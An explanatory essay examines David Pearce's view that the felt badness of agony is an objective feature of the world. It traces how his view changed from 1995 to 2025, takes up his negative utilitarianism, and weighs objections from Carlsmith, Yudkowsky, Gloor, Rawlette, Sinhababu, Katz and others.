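# David Pearce's hedonic moral realism: the pleasure-pain axis as the world's metric of value

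## What does Pearce claim about pain, pleasure and value?

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 1995 manifesto that urges humanity to abolish suffering in all sentient life through biotechnology. According to his biography on the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, he studied philosophy at Oxford and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom in 1998. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people past their biological limits. Pearce's proposal rests on a theory of value. He thinks that the badness of agony is a feature of the world, as real as anything physics describes, and that creatures learn of it by experiencing it.

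Theories of this kind belong to metaethics, which asks what moral judgements are and whether anything could make them true. Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants. The forum essay *debate morality is objective* compares such moral truths to the fact that a person has arms, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. One of them, Brian Tomasik, who writes on animal ethics and the far future, discussed the question with Pearce in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Tomasik thinks that moral statements ultimately reflect the speaker's own preferences, however deep those feel. Like Pearce, he puts reducing suffering first, but they disagree about what, if anything, makes that priority right.

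Hedonic tone is how good or bad an experience feels, as distinct from its other qualities. A warm bath and a good joke are very different experiences, but both feel pleasant, and one may feel more pleasant than the other. Pearce orders experiences by hedonic tone along what he calls the pleasure-pain axis, which runs from the worst suffering through a neutral point, hedonic zero, to the greatest bliss. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), a collection of posts on his website, he puts the present human range at −10 to +10 and imagines a genetically reformed civilisation living between +70 and +100. These numbers are only illustrative, since there is no unit for measuring bliss.

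David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that statements of fact alone don't entail statements about what anyone should do. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap, and anyone who wants to find value among the facts has to answer this problem. For example, "This burn hurts more than that one" is a fact, but "Treat this burn first" seems to need an extra premise, such as that greater pains matter more. According to *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, which defends a view close to Pearce's, many philosophers think that nobody can derive goodness and badness, which concern how the world ought to be, from felt qualities, which concern how it is.

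### Four claims in one phrase

Pearce states his view most briefly in *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), an anniversary interview by William Joy. He says that experience of the pleasure-pain axis "discloses the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value". He also calls agony "self-intimatingly bad", meaning that being in agony is enough to know that it is bad. These phrases contain at least four claims.

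1. How agony feels is an objective fact about the natural world.
2. Badness is part of how agony feels, so agony is bad and not merely disliked.
3. Agony is bad whoever suffers it, and this gives everyone a reason to prevent it.
4. Any mind that fully grasps this will be moved to act.

Pearce doesn't number them, and he tends to run them together, but a reader can accept one and balk at the next.

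The easiest of Pearce's claims to accept is that how agony feels is an objective fact. Tomasik objected in the podcast that philosophers usually use "objective" for things that don't depend on minds, and agony plainly does. Pearce replied that minds are features of the physical world, and that "subjective" can mean either "neither true nor false" or "belonging to first-person experience". In his view, agony is subjective only in the second sense, and that someone is in agony is as much a fact as the mass of an electron. Pearce's realism is therefore unusual, because he thinks nothing would be good or bad without minds, but what is good or bad doesn't depend on what any mind believes about it.

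Pearce claims that the badness of pain is part of how it feels. He told the Future of Life Institute that a person can treat it as an open question whether slavery is bad, as some people have, but that nobody in agony can treat the badness of agony that way. If he is right, at least one kind of fact already contains an evaluation, so nobody needs to bridge Hume's gap to get from "is" to "bad". He called this "hybrid" of description and evaluation very mysterious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thinks the argument is a bad one, uses the name "meta-ethical hedonism" for attempts to show that only pleasure and pain matter because people have a direct access to their value that they lack for anything else.

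Pearce reasons that his suffering is bad for him and that science gives him no reason to think he is special, so suffering is bad for any sentient being anywhere. In the podcast he said that somebody with a complete and impartial view of everyone's experience would "act accordingly", and he described indifference to another's agony as an "epistemological limitation", a kind of ignorance. He therefore says that his view runs counter to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

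### How the view changed after 1995

HedWeb's *Why?*, the manifesto's second chapter, contains a more complicated theory, which Pearce called value-naturalism. It treats value as a distinct quality of experience, comparable to the redness of red. Only some brain states have this quality, and people who make value judgements are reporting, truly or falsely, whether it is present. Pearce distinguishes it from pleasure, mentioning states that are pleasurable without being valued. He calls the identification of value with happiness "untenably simplistic" because plausible counter-examples are too easy to find. He claims only that the two are correlated, since people find happiness valuable unless they have some reason not to. He expects valued and pleasant states to match ever more closely as biotechnology advances.

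Pearce raises an awkward consequence of his own theory. If value is a quality that people report when they sincerely find something valuable, then Hitler, who sincerely found it valuable to persecute Jews, seems to have created some value by doing so. Pearce answers with a theory of perception. He argues that nobody perceives the outside world directly, and that each brain runs its own simulation. On this view, the hateful figures in Hitler's simulation really were hateful, but his own brain had created them. Hitler judged their badness correctly but was catastrophically wrong in thinking it lay outside his own mind. Pearce concedes that readers may find this implication unacceptable, and many surely will, because it means that Hitler was mistaken about perception but not about values.

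A purely hedonic theory is much simpler here. If only pleasure and pain carry value, a persecutor's conviction that he is doing good adds no value to the world, though any pleasure he takes in the persecution would, and his victims' agony counts in full.

In 1995 Pearce was unsure how much felt value matters. A sceptic can compare it to a tickle, which is real and may make you want to respond but doesn't oblige anyone to act. Pearce argues against the comparison but partly concedes the point near the end of the chapter, where he says that valued experiences "may all just be glorified tickles; or they may not", and that nobody knows which. He claims only a prima facie case that producing more of what people value would produce more of what is valuable.

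By the 2018 podcast, Pearce had dropped the separate quality from his account. He said that the pleasure-pain axis is what matters, and that people's preferences matter only so far as they affect it. He accepted the label of moral realist. But when the host asked what he was least certain of, he said he worried about writing "disguised autobiography", because pain had loomed larger in his life than pleasure and he might be turning that into a deep truth about the universe.

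Pearce states the hedonic view most plainly in an undated question-and-answer thread on The Philosophy Forum, where Metaphysician Undercover and other members put objections to him. "Mattering is a function of the pleasure-pain axis," he writes. One member objected that athletes put up with pain to get fit or to win, so they seem to care about some things more than they mind pain. Pearce replied that winning raises a male's chances of mating, which natural selection has made pleasurable, so pleasure is still involved though it isn't obvious. He added that if there were several independent scales of value, people would need a further one, a "meta-axis", to settle trade-offs between them.

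The second argument proves less than Pearce wants. Someone who weighs friendship against comfort needs a way to rank the options, but it doesn't follow that the ranking tracks pleasure. The same member suggested that Nietzsche had used health and the affirmation of life as his master scale. Pearce answered that Nietzsche was in thrall to the pleasure-pain axis like everybody else, which assumes the point in dispute.

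Pearce hardly hedges about value in the 2025 interview. He calls disvalue "an objective feature of reality itself", and is uncertain only about other matters, such as the nature of consciousness and whether the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures. His posts on HedWeb from the same year trace all meaning to hedonic tone. The posts on HedWeb (2026) add that most possible qualities of experience are in themselves neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and that evolution "stumbled on" the pleasure-pain axis, then attached it to perceptions in ways that typically helped genes to spread. So hedonic tone now has the role that Pearce gave to a separate quality of value in 1995. He doesn't tell Joy how he now answers the counter-examples that had once made this view look too simple, though his reply about athletes comes closest to addressing them.

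### A two-sided scale and a one-sided ethic

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which means he gives priority to reducing suffering, even though his scale of value runs from pain to pleasure. Classical utilitarians aim for both less pain and more pleasure. Pearce likes to cite Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose immense joys depend on the torment of a single child, and he would walk away from the city however great those joys were.

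In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes stronger and weaker versions of negative utilitarianism. On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering. On the threshold version, happiness can outweigh small pains but not sufficiently terrible ones. Ord reads Pearce as holding the threshold version because Pearce says that no amount of happiness could justify Auschwitz. Pearce now accepts the label "lexical", which he says he learned from Wikipedia, and takes it to mean that happiness decides between options that involve equal suffering.

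Let S be the total suffering in an outcome and H the total happiness. Under the lexical rule, outcome A is better than outcome B if S(A) < S(B), or if S(A) = S(B) and H(A) > H(B). An empty world, where both totals are 0, is therefore better than a world with one pinprick (S = 1) and a vast amount of happiness (H = 1,000,000), and adding more happiness to the second world doesn't change this. No fixed exchange rate between happiness and suffering gives this result, because however steep the rate, enough happiness would make up for the pinprick.

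The word "metric" fits this lexical rule somewhat awkwardly, because +5 and −5 don't cancel out in Pearce's ethics. He has something closer to two scales that share a zero. The rule also fits poorly with his argument from the meta-axis, which started from the thought that people need a common currency for trade-offs, because under the rule no amount of pleasure can compensate for pain. Karl Popper, to whose remarks Ord traces negative utilitarianism, objected to the very idea of a continuous pleasure-pain scale.

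The positive and negative halves of the scale might both measure a person's wellbeing. Ord suggests this when he raises a similar question about a weaker form of the doctrine, and it is probably Pearce's best answer too. Each point would show how good or bad a life is for the person living it, and points below zero would also show how strong a claim she has on everyone else. Pearce makes roughly this distinction in the 1995 chapter on HedWeb, where he doesn't question the value of making happy people happier but reserves value in the "distinctively moral sense" for the relief of suffering.

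Pearce's position is coherent, but the priority it gives to suffering doesn't come from the pleasure-pain axis. In the thread with Metaphysician Undercover, he says that one can no more disvalue bliss than value agony. If the feel of agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it, then by the same reasoning the feel of bliss should give everyone a reason to produce it. His reply in 2018 was that there is nothing self-intimatingly bad about a system that is insentient or content. That may be true, but it shows only that the absence of bliss isn't bad, not that bliss is any less good. In 1995, Pearce attributed the priority of suffering to compassion.

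He also moves between the absolute and lexical forms of negative utilitarianism. In 1995 he held that pleasure had no inherent moral value. In 2025 he accepts happiness as a tiebreaker, then almost immediately says that preventing and abolishing experience below hedonic zero is all that matters ethically. He says he wants superhuman bliss because a negative utilitarian wants to get rid of boredom, disappointment and even a twinge of regret that life isn't more wonderful, which fits the absolute form. But this argument gives no reason to raise a mildly contented person from +1 to +90 if she never feels such a twinge, because she has no experience below zero to remove. Ord imagines a utopia whose inhabitants lose nearly all their joy and are left with muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian is indifferent to the loss because nobody suffers. The tiebreaker lets Pearce prefer the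 original utopia, but it doesn't resolve Ord's other case, in which one inhabitant of the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. The lexical rule favours muzak and potatoes for everyone if that would prevent the prick.

### The project without the metaethics

Pearce wants to keep these claims separate from what he calls the abolitionist project, the plan to phase out the biology of suffering. He tells Joy that he is torn about discussing negative utilitarianism because the conversation soon turns to whether its adherents should want to destroy the world. He prefers to compare the project to surgical anaesthesia. He told the Future of Life Institute that anaesthesia was controversial for about fifteen years after its introduction in the nineteenth century, but then almost everyone came to take it for granted, without anyone having to settle the nature of value first.

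Pearce's second argument for the project's neutrality is that supporters of a hundred football teams can't all get what they want, but genetic changes could raise every supporter's usual mood without asking anyone to switch teams. In 1995 he rested half of his case on ordinary practical reasoning, arguing that people already spend much of their time trying to be happy, mostly without lasting success, and that biology offers a way that works. Tomasik rejects moral realism but credits *The Hedonistic Imperative* with helping him care more about suffering, which shows that the separation is possible in practice.

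The programme cannot be fully separated from the metaethics. The 1995 chapter on HedWeb treats the programme as "ethically mandatory" only if value judgements can be true and people can reliably tell when they are. Without the metaethics, someone who wants less suffering still has every reason to support the project, but someone who doesn't care, or who thinks suffering is good for the soul, is not mistaken about any fact about value. The project's success would not settle whether the metaethics is true. If gene editing ended pain, philosophers could still ask whether pain had been bad in Pearce's sense or whether everyone had simply hated it.

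## Does experience show that agony is objectively bad?

Pearce's oldest argument about value compares it with colour. People usually think of redness as belonging to tomatoes and fire engines, but they also see red in dreams, with their eyes shut. A person lying awake in the dark would see a red spot if a surgeon stimulated the right patch of her visual cortex. In the 1995 chapter on HedWeb, Pearce concludes that the redness people experience is a property of certain brain states, which light and tomatoes only help to bring about. He then argues that value is the same sort of thing:

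1. Redness, as people experience it, exists only in minds.
2. Minds are brains, and brains are part of the natural world.
3. So experienced redness is part of the natural world, and someone who reports seeing red says something true or false.
4. Value, like redness, is a distinctive quality of some experiences.
5. So value is part of the natural world too, and reports of it are true or false.

The first three steps are enough to show that how agony feels is an objective fact. Physicists don't mention redness or agony in their equations, but Pearce replies that the equations describe only the structure of the world and leave open what has that structure, which could include experience. Readers can reject this theory of consciousness and still accept that a person in agony really is in agony. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, is one of a few dissenters.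 He suspects that fixed felt qualities of this kind don't exist, because changing someone's reactions, memories and motives would also change the experience. But even he concedes that suffering is bad in some sense.

The fourth step is much harder to defend. The first three would also work for an itch, and nobody thinks itchiness is a kind of value. Pearce has to show that some felt quality is itself value, not just a quality people respond to by valuing it. He considers the objection that value judgements are usually about the world. Someone who calls slavery wicked doesn't seem to be describing her own brain. In 1995 he answered with the same theory of perception he applied to Hitler. His later, purely hedonic view doesn't need that theory for the case he cares about most, because someone who says her toothache is awful is talking about her own experience.

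### From "valued" to "valuable"

Pearce himself raises the most serious objection, that he confuses what people value with what deserves to be valued. People desire plenty of things that aren't desirable, so a sceptic can agree that finding something valuable is a distinctive experience but deny that this experience makes anything valuable.

Pearce replies that nobody could sensibly ask "if an experience found really painful was really painful". Even a patient who is wrong about whether her tooth has decayed can hardly be wrong about whether it hurts. He thinks people can't be wrong about value either. He compares the nihilist who claims to find no such quality in his experience to the rare people born unable to feel pain, whose condition casts no doubt on anybody else's pain.

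The comparison works for "painful" because being painful is just feeling a certain way. If "bad" means only "feels bad", then agony is certainly bad, but the sceptic never denied that. If it means something like "worth preventing", then being bad is more than a feeling, and it makes sense to ask whether something that feels awful is worth preventing, even if the answer is obviously yes. Pearce needs a single property that is both the awful feeling and the reason to prevent it. There may be one, but the comparison with pain can't show this, because it works for "bad" only if such a property exists.

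The same gap appears in an argument Pearce had in 2013 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, in the comments under *Decision Theory FAQ*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Pearce wrote that it is "not an open question" whether one's unbearable agony is subjectively disvaluable. He was alluding to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that for any natural property, such as pleasantness, people can still intelligibly ask whether the things that have it are good. Moore concluded that goodness can't be the same thing as any natural property, but Pearce thinks agony is an exception.

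But Pearce closes only the question of whether agony is subjectively disvaluable, and most anti-realists would agree that it is disvaluable to the person in it. To get from there to objective badness, Pearce says that pleasure and pain have a normative aspect built into their nature, and that he has no reason to think he is ontologically special. The second point doesn't help. If his agony is bad only in the sense that he can't help disvaluing it, then his not being special shows only that other people can't help disvaluing theirs. His argument therefore depends on the built-in normative aspect, which he says exists for reasons nobody understands.

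Pearce could appeal to his distinction between two senses of "subjective" and say that the badness of agony is real even though it belongs to first-person experience. But things can seem a certain way, as a matter of objective fact, without being that way. A man who dreams he is flying really does seem to himself to be flying, though he is still in bed. Pearce would presumably answer that flying involves the world outside the dream, whereas the badness of agony involves nothing outside the agony. The disagreement is therefore about whether badness is part of the experience, as Pearce thinks, or a judgment about it, as his critics think.

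### A world where boiling oil hurts nobody

Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, tries to show that no further verdict is needed. He imagines a world physically identical to this one in which nobody feels anything. Philosophers call its inhabitants zombies. Some of them get boiled in oil, but this is only the lowest-ranked outcome in what he calls an "arbitrary utility function", a numerical ranking of what the zombies prefer. Their surgeons still give patients general anaesthetics, which are a waste of public money. His argument seems to run as follows:

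1. In a world without feeling, nothing would inherently matter.
2. This world differs from that one only because its inhabitants feel.
3. So if anything matters here, it matters because of feeling.
4. Nobody can make sense of being in unbearable agony that doesn't matter.
5. So agony inherently matters.

Pearce compresses the last two steps into one sentence: "Agony that doesn't inherently matter isn't agony."

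Many people will share his reaction to the zombie world. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* describes a similar case involving one person, who learns that she will become a zombie but will live for 900 years, become very rich and achieve many of her life's goals. If she cares only about her own wellbeing, she will probably be very disappointed, since she won't experience any of it.

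These cases support the view that nothing matters without consciousness, but they don't show that pleasure and pain make the difference, because taking away all consciousness also takes away curiosity, affection and every felt wish. A better test would be a world whose inhabitants see, think and care about one another but never feel better or worse. Pearce holds in his HedWeb posts that all meaning derives from hedonic tone, so he must say that nothing would matter in that world either. That is much less obvious than it was for the zombies, although he might deny that its inhabitants could really care about anything.

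An anti-realist can also explain the zombie world without accepting that value is objective. Nothing matters there because it contains nobody for things to matter to, while in our world agony matters to the people who suffer it. Pearce's word "inherently" implies more than this, and the thought experiment doesn't support the stronger claim.

The fourth premise is ambiguous in the same way. A feeling that didn't matter at all to the person having it probably wouldn't be agony. But this may only be a fact about how people use the word. In the 1995 chapter on HedWeb, Pearce warns while discussing a different theory that "One can't just define anything into existence," and the same caution applies to his own argument.

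In the 2025 interview on HedWeb, however, Pearce calls such zombies "an oxymoron". He now holds that experience is the intrinsic nature of physical stuff, so a physical copy of this world without experience is impossible. This needn't undermine the argument, since he only called the zombie world "notional" and "fanciful". He could make the same point with a computer game character, who can fall into boiling oil without feeling anything.

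### Is the pull of happiness an illusion?

Yudkowsky thinks he can explain why happiness and agony seem to have value built into them even though they don't. A brain uses internal signals to track what it is motivated to do, but it can't inspect how they work, so the signal for "compelled to do that" seems like a mysterious quality of happiness. When Pearce imagines another mind that fully understands happiness, he has to use his own brain, which supplies its own motivation. So he pictures the other mind as feeling the same pull, and concludes that the pull is part of happiness itself.

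Yudkowsky believes that moral judgements can be true, and that a universe of happiness would be better than a universe of paperclips. But he denies that any truth, moral or otherwise, compels every possible mind that knows it.

Yudkowsky's explanation weakens Pearce's main evidence, because agony would seem inherently bad to creatures like us whether or not it was. It doesn't prove Pearce wrong, since people's belief in built-in value could have an ordinary cause and still be true. In his posts on HedWeb, Pearce says that evolution "recruited" pleasure and pain but can't explain them in any deep sense. He made a similar point about redness in 1995, saying that natural selection explains why animals have colour experiences but not why red looks the way it does. He may be right, but Yudkowsky is explaining a belief about pain, and that belief could have a simple explanation even if nobody ever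 explains the feeling.

Pearce replied more directly by asking whether a mind without motivation could still feel blissfully happy. He has heard that heroin produces bliss without desire. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and the two depend on partly separate systems in the brain. According to Pearce, knocking out the dopamine system and stimulating the opioid receptors in two small "hedonic hotspots" produces bliss without any motivation, while boosting dopamine and blocking the opioid pathways produces desire without pleasure. If so, pleasure can't simply be the way the brain encodes wanting.

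Yudkowsky gave two answers, warning that he was near the limit of what he could say with confidence. First, he said that an experience doesn't reinforce anything unless it leaves some preference for having it again. Heroin users may want nothing while the drug is working, but the thought of it draws them back afterwards. Second, he said that a perfect Buddhist who had lost all capacity for desire and choice would also have lost the capacity for happiness. People might envy that state, but only because they imagine it with minds that still want things.

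The first answer is plausible for heroin, but it makes the link between pleasure and motivation looser than Yudkowsky's original explanation suggested. The second is a conjecture, and Pearce could reasonably reject it. But if a mind can be in perfect bliss and have no motivation, as his reply implies, then experiencing value directly doesn't necessarily move anyone to act. Pearce later needs that experience to motivate people, because he argues that anyone who fully understood suffering would act to prevent it.

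### Feeling bad and being bad

The next objection doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that people know their own experiences directly and can't be mistaken about how pleasure feels. He then asks what they can conclude from this about whether pleasure is good.

If goodness is something over and above the natural world, introspection reveals pleasure, which is part of that world, but not the additional property of goodness. If eating bricks had that property instead, pleasure would feel exactly as it does now and people would still call it good. Pearce takes goodness to be a natural property, but then somebody has to work out which one it is, and knowing how pleasure feels doesn't settle that. On either view, a nihilist can agree that pleasure feels good while denying that it is good.

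Carlsmith illustrates the point with a story about Phoebe, a physicist who has signed a statement refusing to enter an experience machine, a device that would give her a more pleasant but illusory life. Her neighbour Allan, a hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one anyway. Wendell, another neighbour who sees this, is convinced that Allan has wronged her. He is also convinced that the pleasure of his own hot bath is good. A hedonist wants him to keep only the second conviction, because he knows the pleasure directly. But he knows directly only that the bath is pleasant, not the further fact, if it is one, that pleasantness is good. His conviction that the pleasure is good is therefore as open to doubt as his conviction about Phoebe.

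Pearce might say that agony is a stronger case than a hot bath, and Carlsmith agrees that convictions about the badness of pain are unusually strong. Because of that strength, anyone who trusts moral convictions at all should probably trust this one more than most. But then Pearce would be relying on ordinary moral intuition, and he would have to explain why we should disregard Wendell's intuition about Phoebe.

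In a related argument, Gloor distinguishes two meanings of "pleasure is good." The first is that pleasure is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that people often come to desire it, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that everyone ought to value all pleasures, that more is always better, and that no state without pleasure is desirable in itself. Gloor argues that introspection can't establish this second claim, because it concerns how people should behave throughout their lives and not just what pleasure feels like. He says that if only his own life were at stake, he would choose a short and easy one over working hard to reach millions of years of bliss, though he doesn't suppose that hedonists feel pleasure differently from him.

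Gloor's examples are less troubling for Pearce than for hedonists who care mainly about pleasure. One reader replied to Gloor that thought experiments about experience machines stop being persuasive when the machines produce torture. Someone who would easily turn down bliss for the sake of real friends would still find it very hard to see a world full of torture machines as anything but terrible. But an anti-realist would also expect nearly everyone to hate such a world.

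Some philosophers deny even that pain is bad in itself. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield (2023), in *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure*, accept that pain hurts but argue that its badness always comes from its circumstances. They think the usual examples, such as cruelty, mislead people because they combine pain with a moral wrong, and people attribute all the badness to the pain. They model this diagnosis on Hume's argument that people who see one event regularly follow another mistakenly infer a necessary connection between the two. They hold that pain is good when, for instance, it makes someone attend to an injury, and morally bad when it keeps her from doing what is good or right.

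This theory is hard to believe in the worst cases because, taken literally, it seems to imply that agony isn't morally bad when a dying patient has nothing left to do and no injury she can attend to. Pearce can also say that useful pain is bad in itself but worth having for its effects, which would explain why people prefer to get the same benefits without it. Even so, two philosophers who know that pain hurts have denied that it is intrinsically bad, and their denial doesn't seem incoherent.

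Pearce explains such doubts in the 1995 chapter on HedWeb by saying that memory depends on a person's present state, so people who feel fine can't recall how dreadful extreme pain was. That may well be true, but it would also apply to Pearce himself if he felt fine while writing. And someone in agony is hardly in a good position to tell whether the feeling is objectively bad or just impossible to bear.

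### Two attempts to fill the gap

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, a philosopher whose view is close to Pearce's, supplies a premise that he mostly leaves unstated. She calls her theory analytic hedonism because it defines intrinsic goodness as the felt quality that pleasures share, and intrinsic badness as the opposite quality. She imagines a scientist listing everything in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that can only be described as "good" and "bad". If Rawlette is right, an accurate description of experience includes values.

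She also answers Moore better than Pearce does. She says the question "Is pleasure good?" seems open because "good" can mean useful, or good all things considered, and some pleasures are neither. But the claim that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way sounds incoherent to her, as if the speaker were talking about some other feeling.

Rawlette supports this with evidence that badness is a distinct part of the experience of pain. Some patients who take morphine, or who have had a lobotomy, still feel the sensation of pain but no longer find it unpleasant. She also describes how the doctor Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who couldn't feel injuries to their hands and feet. The warning signals didn't stop the patients from hurting themselves. Brand's team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling,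 and the patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that the brain needs a signal that is both felt and motivating. That seems reasonable, but Yudkowsky could accept it too, since he thinks the apparent badness of pain is the brain's record of being motivated.

Carlsmith objects that Rawlette's conclusion depends entirely on her definition. Even if people know directly how pleasure feels, they don't know directly that "good" means "feels like that". Her scientist could write "pleasant" and "unpleasant" in the inventory and leave nothing out. Awkwardly, the definition also makes LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield's position a contradiction in terms rather than just a mistake. Rawlette does at least state the premise that would take Pearce from "feels bad" to "is bad", so readers can see what accepting it involves.

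Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, supplies a different missing step, a reason to trust introspection about value. He measures the reliability of a way of forming beliefs by the share of those beliefs that are true. If it produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 are true, then someone who knows nothing else about one of them should give it a 95.4% chance of being true. His argument has three premises:

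1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Introspection is reliable when it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing, and applies the same reasoning to the badness of displeasure. To support the third premise, he points out that whole societies have thought genocide right, so whatever produced most human moral beliefs must often go wrong. He adds that evolution shaped moral judgement to help people survive and reproduce, and it would be a coincidence if this process also made moral judgement accurate. This gives Pearce a much-needed argument for discounting Wendell's conviction about Phoebe without discounting the conviction that agony is bad.

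The second premise is the weak one. Sinhababu argues that introspection is reliable about ordinary features of experience, such as the loudness of a sound, so people should also trust their introspective judgment that pleasure is good. He compares this with Galileo's telescope, which had proved reliable on Earth before Galileo used it to find Jupiter's moons. But a telescope can reliably detect moons without being able to detect who owns them. Introspection would be a good guide to goodness if goodness were a felt quality like loudness, but the critics deny that it is. The percentages don't help either, because the 46 false beliefs in the example of 1,000 could include every belief about value.

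Sinhababu answers this objection with a second argument, meant to show that pleasure and goodness are the same thing. He says something is good if everyone should be pleased by it, and a feeling is as it should be when it represents its object accurately. He thinks pleasure represents things by resembling them, as a picture does, so it can accurately represent only pleasure. If he is right, we detect goodness whenever we detect pleasure by introspection. But someone who hopes a friend will recover seems to be hoping for the recovery, and it is hard to see why her hope would be accurate only if the recovery were itself a pleasure.

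## Why should one being's agony matter to everyone?

Suppose Pearce is right that agony is bad in itself. A stranger could still ask why she should do anything about somebody else's. Pearce thinks that ignoring it is a mistake about the world, rather like believing that the sun goes round the earth. He argued for this in 2013 in the comments under *Decision Theory FAQ*, which had used a woman called Jane, who wants a hamburger, as an example of a rational agent. Pearce, a vegan, objected that a rational agent would take the cow into account. His argument runs roughly as follows:

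1. Jane's wish for a hamburger and the cow's wish not to have her throat cut are both facts about the world, and neither is more real than the other.
2. The cow's wish is far stronger. Jane would enjoy a veggieburger almost as much, whereas having one's throat cut is horrific.
3. Jane puts her own wish first only because she feels it directly and can barely imagine the cow's.
4. This is a limit on what Jane knows, and it doesn't make her wish more important.
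5. So an ideally rational agent would act on the stronger wish.

Pearce borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "view from nowhere" for a description of the world that doesn't depend on the describer's position, which is what scientists aim for. Physicists stopped treating the earth as the centre of the universe, and Pearce thinks decision theorists should similarly stop privileging any one individual's point of view. He would still give more weight to a cow's preferences than to a mosquito's, because he thinks the cow is more sentient. He also says the argument works for people who reject moral realism, because they too can see that it is arbitrary to favour a weaker preference over a stronger one.

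Pearce blames natural selection for making it hard to see why one being's agony should matter to everyone. Everyone experiences a world centred on their own body, and a parent might sacrifice a small, faraway country rather than lose a child.

Some evidence suggests that people have only partial access to each other's pain. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (Gerrans, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tania Singer and her collaborators gave women mild electric shocks and had them watch their partners receive them. Brain regions associated with distress responded in both cases, but some regions that process bodily sensation responded only to the women's own shocks. So people seem to share some of the distress without the sensation, at least with someone they love.

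Pearce's best comparison is with saving for old age. A young woman tempted to raid her pension fund can't feel her older self's wish not to be destitute, but most people would call her foolish to ignore it. Pearce thinks the cow's wish has the same standing because it is also real, strong and inaccessible to introspection. One reader replied that we have good practical reasons to treat a person as a single agent over time, such as her ability to make enforceable contracts. That explains why the convention is useful, but not why the separation between two people should matter if the forty years between someone's younger and older selves don't.

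### Does Jane believe anything false?

Yudkowsky replied that Jane has no false beliefs about being special. She predicts the world accurately, then does whatever gets Jane the most burgers. His reply fits the Humean view that knowledge moves an agent to act only when combined with a desire the agent already has. Jane can know that the cow's pain is dreadful for the cow, that it far exceeds her own enjoyment of the burger, and that nothing in physics singles her out. She can know all this and still not care without contradicting herself. Carlsmith would add that even perfect acquaintance with the cow's pain gives her only one more description of how things are.

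Other readers questioned whether there was any illusion to correct. A robot is also at the centre of its own world, because that is where its sensors are, and even the most altruistic person sees everything from where she is standing. This undermines Pearce's comparison with astronomy, because Jane can care most about herself without being wrong about where she is, whereas people who put the earth at the centre of the universe were wrong about where it was.

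The view from nowhere also proves less than Pearce needs. It gives Jane no special importance, but at least three views about reasons treat her and the cow alike: everyone has a reason to prevent all agony, each creature has a reason to prevent only its own, or nobody has any such reason. Nagel himself didn't think the external view made other perspectives redundant. Boyle (2023) quotes him as saying that reasons for action look different to an agent or a victim than they do from outside.

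One reader tested Pearce's argument by confessing that he had burned ants with a magnifying glass and enjoyed it partly because he believed they were suffering. Pearce answered that anyone who finds panic enjoyable has misrepresented it. Stimulating the right part of the brain, he said, can make everything seem funny, even your own child drowning, but the drowning isn't funny. This answers someone who mistakes the ants' suffering for fun, but not a sadist, who knows that his victim is suffering and enjoys it for that reason. It applies even less to Jane, who doesn't enjoy the cow's death but simply doesn't mind it.

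Another reader defended Pearce by arguing that if harming cows really is bad, a rational person should believe that it is, and that someone who believes an action is bad presumably shouldn't do it, other things being equal. The reply was that a rational person should believe moral facts if there are any, but that this doesn't show there are any. I think this reply puts the burden of proof in the right place.

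Jane has missed something if agony is objectively bad, but not otherwise, so the case against her depends on the moral realism that Pearce said he could do without.

### From bad for the cow to bad for everyone

Pearce still needs an argument that the cow's agony gives Jane a reason to act. Rachels (1998) argues in *Hedonic value* that pain matters because of its intrinsic nature. He concludes that people have as much reason to promote someone else's pleasure and relief from pain as their own. This is attractive because whose pain it is doesn't seem to be part of how bad it feels. But an egoist could agree that the cow's pain is as bad as her own would be and still hold that a pain gives reasons only to the creature that has it.

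Leonard Katz, in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, attacks the version of the Humean view on which all reasons come from desires. He imagines someone so depressed that she has lost every desire that treatment would serve. On that view she has no reason to accept treatment, even if it would work. Katz thinks this is a serious objection, and many readers will agree. If the prospect of relief gives the depressed woman a reason regardless of her desires, then Jane's lack of desire doesn't settle whether Jane has a reason to spare the cow. Katz adds that such reasons seem to apply to anyone who can help, and he cites Nagel, who is closer to Pearce on pain than on reasons in general.

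Katz also describes Jane's failing more plausibly than Pearce does. He says people can fail to respond to a reason without contradicting themselves or reasoning badly. Jane could therefore be well informed and perfectly logical and still be wrong to order the hamburger. This view survives Yudkowsky's reply, but to adopt it Pearce would have to give up the idea that selfishness is always a kind of ignorance.

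Katz also gives a more balanced account of evolution, in which natural selection has revealed some suffering as well as hiding some. Young mammals depend on carers who can read their distress, and the brain systems for perceiving one's own emotions overlap with those for perceiving other people's. Katz suggests that infants feel the badness of pain before they can tell themselves apart from others, and that evolution may discredit the later habit of favouring oneself rather than the earlier feeling. But an infant who can't yet make the distinction hasn't discovered that it is unimportant. Katz admits that he may be replacing one evolutionary just-so story with another.

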